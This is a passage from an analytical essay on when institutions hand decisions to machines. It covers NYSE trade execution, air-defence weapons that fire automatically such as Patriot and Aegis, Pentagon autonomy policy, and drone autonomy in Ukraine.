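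In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argued the other side by imagining about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of states. Cheating is harder to spot with that many competitors. When one of two factories cheats, the other loses 30, but if the same loss is spread over nineteen rivals, each loses less than 2 and may not notice. Davidson also described why using AI to check compliance could fail: one country's AI could vouch for another's only after inspecting its code and training data, and the second country would refuse, fearing that the inspector would pass on what it learned. He still leaned towards thinking that leaders could coordinate, partly because he expects power to be more concentrated than in this scenario.

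Restraint in delegation is especially hard to verify, because real authority can pass to an AI while people keep formal authority. If two armies agreed that an officer must approve every strike, each could confirm that the other's officers have approve buttons, but could not easily find out whether those officers read what they approve. Such an agreement might last for decades after it had stopped having any effect. Any joint limits that AI companies adopt will face the same difficulty. Rivals can more easily check a ban on something visible, such as a type of weapon or a very large data centre.

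A government can penalise all companies that delegate. In the example with v = 15, a fine of more than 15 for delegating makes both owners keep control, and neither has to trust the other. States such as the United States and China lack this option because no authority can fine them in that way.

### Where control should survive

These are predictions about what institutions do, whatever their leaders say they want.

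1. **Small gains.** Decision-makers should hold out when delegating would raise earnings by 5% and give way when it would raise them by 30%. With a typical premium of about 10%, most of the real disputes should fall in between.
2. **Nobody above who disagrees.** A profession that loves its work can delay automation, but it should lose once owners or customers who don't share the feeling have a cheaper alternative.
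3. **Weak competition, or money to spare.** Monopolies and well-funded public bodies should keep control longest. If a rival without the same attachment appears, the delay should last about as long as the institution can bear the losses.
4. **Visible delegation.** Agreements to hold back should last where rivals are few and can quickly see who has broken them, or where a regulator punishes everyone who does.
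5. **Time to check.** Where a decision goes stale before a person can examine it, real authority should pass to the machine even if the law still requires a signature.

This account would be less plausible if a monopolist automated early even though its managers didn't want to and the savings were small. It would also be less plausible if the owners in an industry kept making decisions themselves for decades while a much cheaper automated rival took their customers.

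## Why did the New York Stock Exchange give up human execution of trades?

People on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) kept executing trades by hand for nearly thirty years after a machine could probably have done the work. For most of those years, rivals had to respect the exchange's prices however slowly it traded, so the delay by itself doesn't show that owners who like being in charge can hold out against faster rivals. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, voted to end that protection in 2005. Less than five years later, the exchange had automated execution during the trading day but had still lost about two-thirds of its market share.

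### The specialist's job

Each stock had one specialist, a dealer who ran the market in that stock from a fixed post on the trading floor. An investor who wanted shares called a broker, whose colleague on the floor carried the order to the post. The specialist collected orders from the brokers there, found a price at which buying and selling balanced, and gave everyone that price. When buyers or sellers were scarce, the specialist was supposed to trade with their own firm's money to keep the price moving smoothly. The specialist had to execute each trade manually, and the exchange offered no automatic execution until 2000 (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007, *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*).

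Specialists on the trading floor could see other people's orders. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015), a study of the floor between 2003 and 2012, describes a broker who consulted a specialist before handing over a large buy order. The specialist thought it "a little heavy", meaning that many others were buying and the broker might do better later. Hints like this helped big investors trade without moving the price against themselves. They also suggest why the specialist's job was valuable, since someone who knows what others are about to buy can buy it first.

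Floor brokers, floor traders and specialists owned and governed the exchange, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, an online history of American share trading. So they decided whether to install machines that would take over their own work.

### Automating everything except the trade

The New York Stock Exchange had an early chance to move trading onto computers. Trading volume had grown from about 2 million shares a day in 1950 to about 10 million in 1968, and brokers' back offices were so far behind that the exchange closed on Wednesdays for the second half of that year. A joint team from the NYSE and IBM proposed moving all trading to computer terminals. A former brokerage manager, writing for Mondo Visione in 2006, says the exchange's management suppressed the report without showing it to the board, apparently for fear that computers would take away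 floor members' advantage over investors, though this is a critic's interpretation of management's motives. The plan would have let members trade from offices under much the same rules as before, so rejecting it was not quite the same as refusing to let a machine decide.

The members were happy to automate almost everything except the execution of trades. From 1976 a computer system carried small orders to the specialist's post, and its 1984 successor took orders of up to 2,000 shares. Specialists had kept their lists of waiting orders on paper, but within 18 months of the 1987 crash the whole floor was using electronic ones. The exchange spent more than $1 billion on screens, phones and handheld terminals between 1982 and 1995. The former SEC economist Larry Harris told the SEC Historical Society that machines did more and more of the processing, "but the specialists still had to basically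 press the button".

The clearest sign that the NYSE chose to keep human execution comes from a system that linked it to other American exchanges in 1978. Bill Lupien, who had suggested the link on behalf of the Pacific exchange, recalled that "there's no question we could have done it automated" but that the NYSE "didn't want to". Instead, a teletype machine printed orders from other exchanges, and the paper went to a specialist. Lupien was speaking for a rival, almost forty years later, but the system's design supports his account.

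In 1980, the NYSE's chairman, William Batten, gave the official reason for keeping human execution, saying that the exchange's technology was "designed to respect the crucial importance of human judgment in making execution decisions". Batten had come from outside the exchange and had pushed its members to adopt more technology, so he was not protecting a job of his own, but he worked for people who were protecting theirs.

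If Lupien is right, the exchange delayed full automatic execution for 28 years, from 1978 to 2006. A sceptic could count from 1996, when an electronic venue called Island began matching share orders by algorithm, which would make the delay ten years. Either delay is far longer than differences in software quality can easily explain.

### The rule that let traders go elsewhere

American trading rules discouraged "trade-throughs", in which one market executes an order at a worse price than another is displaying. Suppose an NYSE specialist offered a share at $20.00 and an electronic market offered it at $20.01. A buyer in a hurry might accept the extra cent, but the electronic market was not supposed to fill the order at $20.01 while the specialist's offer stood, even if a human would take ten seconds or more to respond. Besides protecting investors from bad prices, the rule protected the NYSE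 from faster competitors.

Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, kept this protection only for prices that a trader could get automatically. Traders could ignore any market that failed to respond within one second. Beunza and Millo call this a mandate to automate, and people at the exchange told them that it had automated because the law required it to. But the SEC did not ban trading by hand, and the exchange could have continued it if it was willing to let everyone else bypass it.

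The SEC (2010) reported that the NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% in January 2005 to 25.1% in October 2009. The decline came even though the exchange's average time to execute a small order that could trade at once fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7 over the same period.

The yearly figures that Beunza and Millo give show when it lost them.

| Year | NYSE share of trading in its listed stocks | What happened |
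|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 76% | SEC adopts Regulation NMS |
| 2006 | 71% | Automatic execution expands from October |
| 2007 | 44% | The one-second standard takes effect |
| 2008 | 29% | Redesigned system starts in November |
| 2009 | 27% | |
| 2010 | 28% | |
| 2012 | 24% | |

The exchange first responded to the rule with a system called Hybrid, which it extended to nearly all its stocks between October 2006 and January 2007. Before Hybrid, customers had to request automatic execution and could get it for at most 1,099 shares. Hybrid made it the default for orders of up to a million shares. Specialists could still hold auctions at their posts while the computer matched orders, but people couldn't keep up. By the time a specialist had agreed a price with the brokers, somebody had already taken it, or as one put it, "the order walks away from you". The computer was also slow, taking 360 milliseconds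 to process an order when competitors took about ten.

Most of the market share the exchange lost was lost after Hybrid began, so it is hard to blame human execution alone. Some of the new electronic markets charged very little and were owned by the banks that traded on them. A business that loses its legal protection will usually lose customers to cheaper rivals, whether people or computers do the work. Still, the exchange would have been better prepared to compete if it had spent the previous decade learning to run a fast electronic trading system.

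In its second attempt, in November 2008, the exchange stopped having people and machines do the same job at the same time. Specialists became "designated market makers", who traded through algorithms during the day. They lost their advance look at other people's orders and got subsidies in return. They ran auctions by hand only at the opening, at the close and when something went wrong.

Beunza and Millo credit this redesign with stopping the decline, although the exchange's share had already fallen to 29% in the year the redesign began. The effect on the floor firms is clearer. Floor participants' share of the exchange's volume rose from 11% in early 2007 to 22% in 2009. But much of that recovery came from the firms' own algorithms, so the redesign did more to preserve their business than to keep decisions in human hands.

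### Income or control?

The floor members' behaviour fits a wish to protect their income at least as well as a wish for control. In 2003 the SEC accused specialists of trading ahead of customers and freezing the automatic system that handled small orders. Specialist firms agreed to pay $240 million to settle, though a judge later overturned convictions in a related case. The specialists told Beunza and Millo that they froze the system because nobody can finish an auction while the price keeps moving. Both explanations may be true, since deciding when a trade happened let specialists keep order and also let dishonest ones make money.

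We can separate the wish to protect income from the wish to keep control by checking whether people give up a decision once somebody pays them enough. John Thain, who became chief executive in 2004, bought out the members and turned the exchange into a public company. It merged with Archipelago, an electronic exchange, and floor trading shrank to a tenth of its revenue. Later, specialists gave up their old privileges in return for algorithms and subsidies. They seem to have cared more about income than control. But they made these bargains when their position was already collapsing, and one specialist firm had handed back its licence as worthless. Nobody made them a generous offer in 1985, so we can't tell whether they would have accepted one then.

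Batten was also partly right to defend human judgement. Hendershott and Moulton compared 500 NYSE stocks with similar stocks on Nasdaq, its electronic rival, before and after Hybrid. As floor trading fell, orders executed faster, but trading costs and short-lived price swings increased. Traders who meet every day can punish a colleague who takes advantage of them, and some of that discipline disappeared. So an exchange that cared only about its customers might have kept some human execution, but it is unlikely to have kept it for three decades.

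Capacity was also a problem. Catherine Kinney, the exchange's president in the mid-2000s, told the SEC Historical Society that officials knew before the new rule that specialists could never handle the volume needed to compete with automated markets. She may well be right, but volume had been a problem since 1968. What changed between 2004 and 2006 was that the owners were selling up and the regulator had opened the market.

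The case therefore supports the claim that people who own the institution they work in can put off automation for decades if a rule protects them from faster rivals, but give way within a year or two of losing that protection. This is what the model of two rival factories predicts once a competitor appears. The case is poor evidence of how strongly the members valued control for its own sake, because for most of the period control and income came from the same activity. It also does not show that competition alone ended human execution, since a regulator decided that slow markets should have to compete.

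The company did much better than its trading floor. In September 2009 the NYSE handled 14.7% of American share trading, and the electronic exchange it had bought, by then called NYSE Arca, handled another 13.2%. The new shareholders had no particular reason to care which exchange handled the trades.

### What the humans kept, and whether it helped

People kept running the opening and closing auctions, partly because the one-second standard didn't apply to them. These auctions brought in as much as 70% of specialists' income. People also kept a role in emergencies. If a stock's price moved too far too quickly, the exchange's computer stopped executing trades automatically and the specialist had to find a price.

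The most famous test of that arrangement was the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as fast, and shares in a few large companies briefly sold for a cent. For a quarter of an hour the NYSE floor was full of people shouting again. The Los Angeles Times, in *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges*, reported that about 1,500 people worked there by then, half as many as ten years before.

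Afterwards the exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the stock's price at 2:40 p.m., according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the futures and stock regulators. Nasdaq cancelled 12,306 of them, NYSE Arca 4,903 and BATS (a newer electronic exchange) 1,094, while the NYSE cancelled none.

Beunza and Millo credit the people on the floor. Brokers ran to the specialists' posts and worked out that no news could explain the fall in prices. Specialists, unlike most high-speed traders, had a duty to keep trading. Procter & Gamble's shares never fell below $56 on the NYSE but touched $39.37 elsewhere.

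Beunza and Millo compare the NYSE with NYSE Arca because Arca had the same owner but no floor. The comparison is less fair than it looks because Arca was more exposed to the securities with cancelled trades. Nearly 83% of those securities did not trade on the NYSE at all. Most were exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share, and Arca was the main market for them.

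This objection doesn't explain all of the NYSE's advantage. Kissane (2010), the exchange's corporate secretary, wrote to the SEC that 15% of the cancelled trades were in NYSE-listed stocks, which comes to more than 2,000. The exchange had about a quarter of the market at the time, so it would have had to cancel several hundred trades if bad trades had fallen evenly across venues. Something about the exchange protected the orders that people sent there.

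The New York Stock Exchange may have had no cancelled trades because it paused trading, rather than because people handled the trades. The regulators' staff thought the pauses were probably the reason. In Chicago, a computer stopped trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds, and the price rose when trading resumed, with no specialist involved. BATS had no trading floor, yet it accounted for only 5.3% of the cancelled trades, compared with 16.5% of all trades, perhaps because of how it handled the absurdly low placeholder bids that some dealers left in the system.

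Kissane's own figures also make it hard to believe that human judgement played much part in an ordinary pause. The NYSE paused automatic trading 171,000 times in April 2010, for a total of nearly 150,000 seconds. The average pause therefore lasted less than a second, too short for anyone to run to another part of the floor. Pauses on 6 May may have lasted longer. Beunza and Millo say that there were over 70,000 that day, compared with about 50 on a normal day. But April's total averages roughly 8,000 a day, and Kissane gives 70,000 as the number for a period of almost three weeks in June.

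The floor also did not protect the companies listed on it. About 1.7% of NYSE-listed securities had trades cancelled on at least one market, compared with 1.4% of Nasdaq-listed ones. Larry Leibowitz, the exchange's chief operating officer, explained to a Senate subcommittee that when the NYSE slowed down, Regulation NMS let traders bypass it for electronic markets that hadn't (*Testimony of Larry Leibowitz*, 2010). Some critics thought this worsened the crash by sending sell orders to markets with few buyers. The regulators' staff had not settled the question when they reported.

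Better evidence that the floor was useful came ten years later, when the NYSE closed it from 23 March to 26 May 2020 because of Covid-19 and trading continued electronically. *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, by Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, found that trading costs, volatility and pricing errors rose in the affected stocks. So human traders were still improving trading in those stocks, but the market worked without them.

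### Slowing down together

By 2008, high-speed firms were executing trades in three to seven milliseconds. In 2010, the NYSE opened a data centre in New Jersey where traders could pay to put their computers a few feet from the exchange's own. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) explain in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* why no trader could sensibly opt out of the race for speed.

Suppose a dealer is offering shares at $100 when a price jump in Chicago makes the offer too cheap. The dealer rushes to cancel it while other fast traders rush to accept it. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If ten equally fast firms react, including the dealer, another firm accepts the offer first nine times out of ten, and the dealer loses money. A dealer who waited for a person to check would lose almost every time. All the firms therefore pay for speed, and none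 stays faster than the others for long. For one pair of products that track the same American share index, Budish and colleagues found that the typical chance to profit from a price gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, while the profit per chance barely changed.

Their remedy is to collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price, so that arriving a millisecond early is worth very little. This is rather like the specialist's old auction, run by a computer. But an individual trader can't introduce it, because the exchange has to change the rules for everyone who trades there.

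Leibowitz made the same argument about pauses, telling the senators that one only really works if other markets observe it too. In June 2010 all the American stock exchanges began a trial of circuit breakers for single stocks. If a large company's shares moved 10% within five minutes, trading in them stopped everywhere for five minutes. Its replacement began in 2013, also as a trial, and the SEC made it permanent in 2019. It blocks trades outside a moving band of prices and pauses the stock if it stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Separate breakers halt the entire stock market after a 7% fall, as they did four times in March 2020. An exchange doesn't lose customers by stopping, because its competitors have to stop too.

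Individual firms also needed a way to stop runaway trading. On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of its eight order-routing servers, which still held a piece of obsolete code. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades. Knight's staff were supervising the system, but it was trading far too fast for them to keep up. They couldn't find the fault, and one of their attempts to fix it made things worse, because they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working.

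The SEC had adopted a rule in 2010 that required every broker with direct access to an exchange to have automatic checks that block erroneous orders before they go out. Knight's checks were inadequate, and it paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under that rule. A 2014 rule required exchanges and other large trading venues to test their systems and plan for failures. Each measure shifted some control away from fast machines, but none of it went back to the specialists. Regulators and exchanges now set the limits in advance, and computers enforce them.

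The NYSE reopened its floor after the pandemic, and designated market makers and brokers still work there, most visibly at the opening and the close. Between those times, computers match orders. By the early 2020s, several firms in the specialists' old role, including Citadel Securities and Virtu, were high-speed trading companies.

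## Why were air-defence weapons allowed to fire without a human order?

A warship that is too slow to shoot at an incoming missile may lose its crew, while a stock exchange that trades too slowly loses customers. The US Navy was fitting its ships with guns that could open fire by themselves in 1980, twenty years before the New York Stock Exchange offered automatic execution. Officers stopped approving each shot but still chose when the guns could fire and at what. How much control that left them depends on how well those choices work when something unexpected flies near the ship.

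### Officers and the first air-defence computers

In the 1950s the US Air Force built SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent their readings to computers, which combined them into one picture of the sky. Human operators decided what to attack. They picked out an aircraft by pointing a light gun at a screen, judged whether it was hostile and assigned a fighter or a missile to it. The computer then worked out the interception course and could steer some fighters through their autopilots.

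Many of the officers were wary, according to Paul Edwards's *The Closed World* (1996), a history of Cold War computing. Their careers had taught them to value flying skill and personal leadership, and civilian engineers were now proposing to run air battles from concrete blockhouses.

Much of this opposition was about strategy and money, though it looks like a wish for control. The Air Force's leaders believed in bombers and didn't want air defence to drain their budget. Hoyt Vandenberg, the chief of staff, scorned the hope that electronics could completely block an air attack. By the early 1960s the Air Force was ordering computerised command systems for its bombers too, so its officers probably had no strong objection to the computers themselves.

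### How long does a crew have?

A radar 20 metres above the sea can't detect a missile flying 3 metres above the waves until it comes over the horizon, about 25 km away. At 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of a French Exocet, the missile arrives 83 seconds later. A supersonic missile flying at 850 metres per second arrives in 29 seconds.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose they want to hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship, to leave room for a second attempt. The radar needs 5 seconds to confirm that it is tracking something real, and identifying the object takes another 10. An interceptor flying at 1,000 metres per second then needs 5 seconds to cover the 5 km. These round numbers are illustrative, and real ones vary with the ship and the weather.

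| | Seconds left at 300 m/s | Seconds left at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile appears at 25 km | 83.3 | 29.4 |
| After allowing for a hit at 5 km | 66.7 | 23.5 |
| After confirming the track | 61.7 | 18.5 |
| After identifying the object | 51.7 | 8.5 |
| After allowing for the interceptor's flight | 46.7 | 3.5 |

An officer can press a button in 3.5 seconds but can't investigate whether the target is real. The slower missile leaves 47 seconds, which is enough for a proper decision unless several arrive at once. If one officer has to judge four arriving together, that leaves about 12 seconds for each. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss in this position approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because checking it first would make the decision too late to be useful.

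Crews have so little time partly because they lack equipment to detect missiles earlier. If a radar aircraft spotted the faster missile 100 km out, the crew would have about 92 seconds to decide. A navy determined to keep a person in the loop could buy more early warning, though it could never count on having it everywhere.

### From approving shots to setting rules

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American advocacy group, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as long-serving US systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. Crews have a different kind of control over each system.

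Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. Its range is only about 1.5 km, which a slow anti-ship missile covers in 5 seconds and a fast one in less than 2. In automatic mode it searches, tracks and fires without a human order, so the crew's main decision is whether to switch that mode on. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was on standby.

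Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, gives the crew finer choices. They can approve every launch. They can also write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, that describe which objects the computer should treat as targets. A rule might cover anything that approaches from a given direction, below a given height and above a given speed. The crew then choose whether the computer fires at objects that match the rule or only recommends firing.

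Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where nearly everything on the radar would be hostile and mistakes would be a minor concern. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where airliners and friendly jets also fly.

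Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army for more than 35 years, took part in studies that found the automatic mode handled ambiguous cases too poorly to be used against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use that mode. The ban lasted until the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq began firing Scud ballistic missiles. The missiles arrived too fast for anyone to approve each step, so crews switched to automatic. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew hit one, and the Army was very pleased with the system after the war.

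For seven years, the Army had a machine that could fire by itself but told its crews not to let it. The reason given was that the software made mistakes, not that people wanted to stay in control. The Army dropped its objection when a threat appeared that people couldn't handle, even though the software was still bad at telling friend from foe.

### An airliner and two allied jets

On 3 July 1988, fourteen months after the attack on the Stark, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They warned it by radio and got no reply, and about seven minutes after take-off the ship fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers had authorised the shot, so the ship's Aegis combat system had not fired by itself.

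The ship's computer correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while sailors in the control room reported that it was descending towards them. They seem to have seen what they expected from an attacker. The equipment made this mistake easier, because the main displays didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing, and someone had to compare successive altitude readings to tell. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdown as evidence that flaws in how the armed forces buy and develop software contribute to military accidents.

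An automatic rule might have spared Iran Air 655. A rule that covered only fast, low-flying missiles would not have matched a passenger jet climbing through several thousand metres, though a rule for any unidentified aircraft from that direction could have matched it. Human judgment did not protect the airliner, even though the crew had minutes to decide. Crews also fired the missiles that brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines all three cases.

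Patriot's failures in 2003 were of the opposite kind. Early in the invasion of Iraq, the system misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules allowed crews to shoot at such missiles in self-defence, and the battery shot the Tornado down.

Hawley recounts that commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. He had forgotten, or never knew, that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired. Its interceptor searched for the missile, detected a US Navy F-18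 and destroyed it.

Because of the extra safeguard, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. A person acted just before the launch, as the commanders had wanted, but nobody decided to shoot at that target. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he could still have cancelled the engagement while the missile was in the air. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

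Both cases also show how control exercised in advance can fail. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. Commanders had limited it to ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles. The crews stayed within those limits, but limits on target types work only if targets are classified correctly, and the system misclassified both aircraft.

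### Why did the crews trust it?

Patriot did well against ballistic missiles in 2003. The board counted nine that threatened defended areas. Patriot engaged all nine and almost certainly stopped every one, and none did any damage. But Hawley points out that two of Patriot's eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft.

Even an accurate system can fire on friendly aircraft if they vastly outnumber enemy targets. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot batteries had observed every sortie once, there would have been nearly 2.5 million chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. An error rate of one in a million would produce two or three wrong engagements. The board's estimate of possible observations was also in the millions. It concluded that a largely automatic protocol, with operators "trained to trust the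 system's software", suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

Automation was only one cause. The radio equipment that identifies friendly aircraft performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and batteries were often poorly connected to everyone else. A human with the same information might have fired too. In a third incident, an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

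Still, the crews were unprepared to catch the system's errors. After the Gulf War, Hawley writes, the Army shortened their training and staffed the batteries with less experienced people. Trainees practised fixed drills and learned little about when to doubt the system. The general who asked for an investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned of such accidents in a 1992 paper, so he has some interest in showing that the Army should have listened. But the board, working separately, also found that operators had learned to trust the software.

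As a remedy, the board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. Hawley doubts that people can exercise it well, because they are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in within seconds. The F-18 incident supports his doubt, since it happened after commanders had added a human check. He thinks an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he is unsure what training would be good enough. He still does not want to abolish automatic fire, because he thinks operators who trusted the machine too little would also get people killed during a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

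The Army added checks to the launch sequence, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught crews to question how the system had classified a target. However, it did not lengthen training by much, and soldiers kept moving to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley wrote that, as of 2017, similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

Other services have handled the same problem differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis as a case study of how an organisation's policies and procedures affect automation bias. This is consistent with Patriot's own history, since the Army forbade the automatic mode in 1984 but had come to rely on it by 2003.

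### What does the Pentagon require?

American policy has never required a person to approve every shot. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them with no more human input after someone has switched it on. Weapons that an operator can override also count, so Phalanx in automatic mode is autonomous even when a sailor is watching it.

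Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use, unless the deputy secretary waives this for an urgent military need. Supervised defensive systems are exempt if they meet these conditions:

- An operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- The targets are "materiel", meaning equipment. The term ordinarily includes aircraft, even with people inside.
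- The purpose is local defence against attacks that leave very little time or come in overwhelming numbers.
- The weapon protects an installation with people in it, or a vehicle or ship with people on board.

A separate exemption covers the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles and vessels. Its justification is weaker, because these craft have no crew on board who could die while an officer decides whether to fire.

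So the policy is most permissive for the weapons that leave humans the least time to decide. It requires that an operator be able to intervene, but a crew with 3.5 seconds could have a working stop button and no time to judge whether to press it. Hawley makes a similar complaint about "positive human control", an older requirement that nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered it satisfied as long as someone was at the console. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision did not radically change the 2012 policy, and called it an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons.

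Congress was stricter about strategic missile defences. Hawley cites a law from the late 1980s that barred federal agencies from developing command systems that would let these defences fire at ballistic missiles early in their flight without "affirmative human decision". A mistake by such a system might have helped to start a nuclear war, whereas a mistake by Phalanx would at worst destroy an aircraft or damage a ship.

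On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days and to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. CSIS wants the directive's definitions to cover the software that connects sensors to weapons, while Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more modest update.

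The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". This describes a human on the loop, because it does not require officers to approve each action.

### Who lost control?

Operators lost the most control when these weapons were allowed to fire automatically. A Patriot crew decides whether to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it has perhaps a few seconds to object. Commanders gave up much less, since they rarely decided on individual shots. A captain who sets the zones, speeds and target types before a battle may even gain control, because the machine will follow those settings more exactly than a frightened junior officer would.

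Senior commanders also took back the decision to fire in 2003. After the loss of the F-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, stopped them from firing even in self-defence without its specific authorisation. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get authorisation, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the order did no harm. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. Under daily missile attack, people would have died because of such an order, and it is hard to believe that it would have lasted.

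Commanders therefore chose a different form of control. They decide what kinds of object the machine can attack, but the software classifies each object. This is a serious weakness, because it gives real authority to the software's designers. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence it. ARI argues more generally that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and wants the armed forces to certify designs before signing a contract.

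There is little sign here that officers held out because they liked being in charge. The Army initially banned automatic fire because of the software's errors, and it dropped the ban during the first war in which Patriot had to stop ballistic missiles. The model of two rivals predicts this when refusing to delegate could lead to deaths within a minute. A control premium of 10% or 50% would have made no difference.

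Commanders might not delegate other decisions as readily. Air defence suits rules made in advance because an officer can describe an incoming missile by its speed, height and direction, and almost never wants to let one through. Choosing whom to attack on the ground is much harder to reduce to a few settings, and officers usually have more than 3.5 seconds to make that choice themselves.

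## Are armed forces keeping humans in strike decisions?

Air-defence crews stopped approving each shot because they had only seconds to decide. Attackers usually have minutes, hours or weeks to choose a target, so commanders who value control could usually keep a human making the decision. In Ukraine, people still seem to choose the target in most drone strikes, although software increasingly flies the drone for the last part of its flight. American officers still approve targets, but AI helps to propose so many that an approval may involve very little checking.

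### Why drones are gaining autonomy

Most attack drones in Ukraine are small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. Jamming overwhelms the radio link with noise, and the drone crashes or drifts off course. An official quoted in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* said that only 30–50% of manually flown drones were hitting their targets by mid-2024.

Pilots usually deal with a failing link by marking a target on the screen while the link still works. Software then follows that patch of the image and steers the drone towards it, typically over the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense (2025). According to the newsletter Trench Art, large-scale use of such guidance began in 2025 for short-range drones and in 2026 for longer-range ones. The pilot still chooses the target, but can't call off the attack if a child walks into view after the link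 fails. This is a smaller loss of control than it may sound, because gunners have never been able to call back a shell either.

An army can counter jamming without delegating to AI. A drone can trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But a cable limits how far a drone can go, and each drone still needs its own pilot.

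Pilots are scarce, and Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes Ukraine as running out of soldiers. This shortage makes autonomy attractive even without jamming. Suppose a flight takes 20 minutes and choosing the target takes one. A pilot who flies by hand can manage three attacks an hour. If software flies the drones and the pilot only approves the targets, the same pilot could handle up to 60. An army short of pilots therefore gains most of what it needs by automating the flying, and it can keep human approval as long as someone can still communicate with the drone.

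### Two attacks in which software picked the target

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew to the front and switched to a "Terminator Mode", in which they attacked whatever their software recognised as a target in a chosen area and sent back no video. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), pilots who later flew other drones over the area found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

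Kokhanovskyy's account is the only evidence for these deaths, as UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* acknowledges. He sells drones, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. Even if he is right, it is unclear whether the ten machines did better than ten pilots would have.

Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous attacks and requires a person to verify the target. A Ukrainian commander quoted in InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and make the key decisions themselves. But other officials told reporters that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

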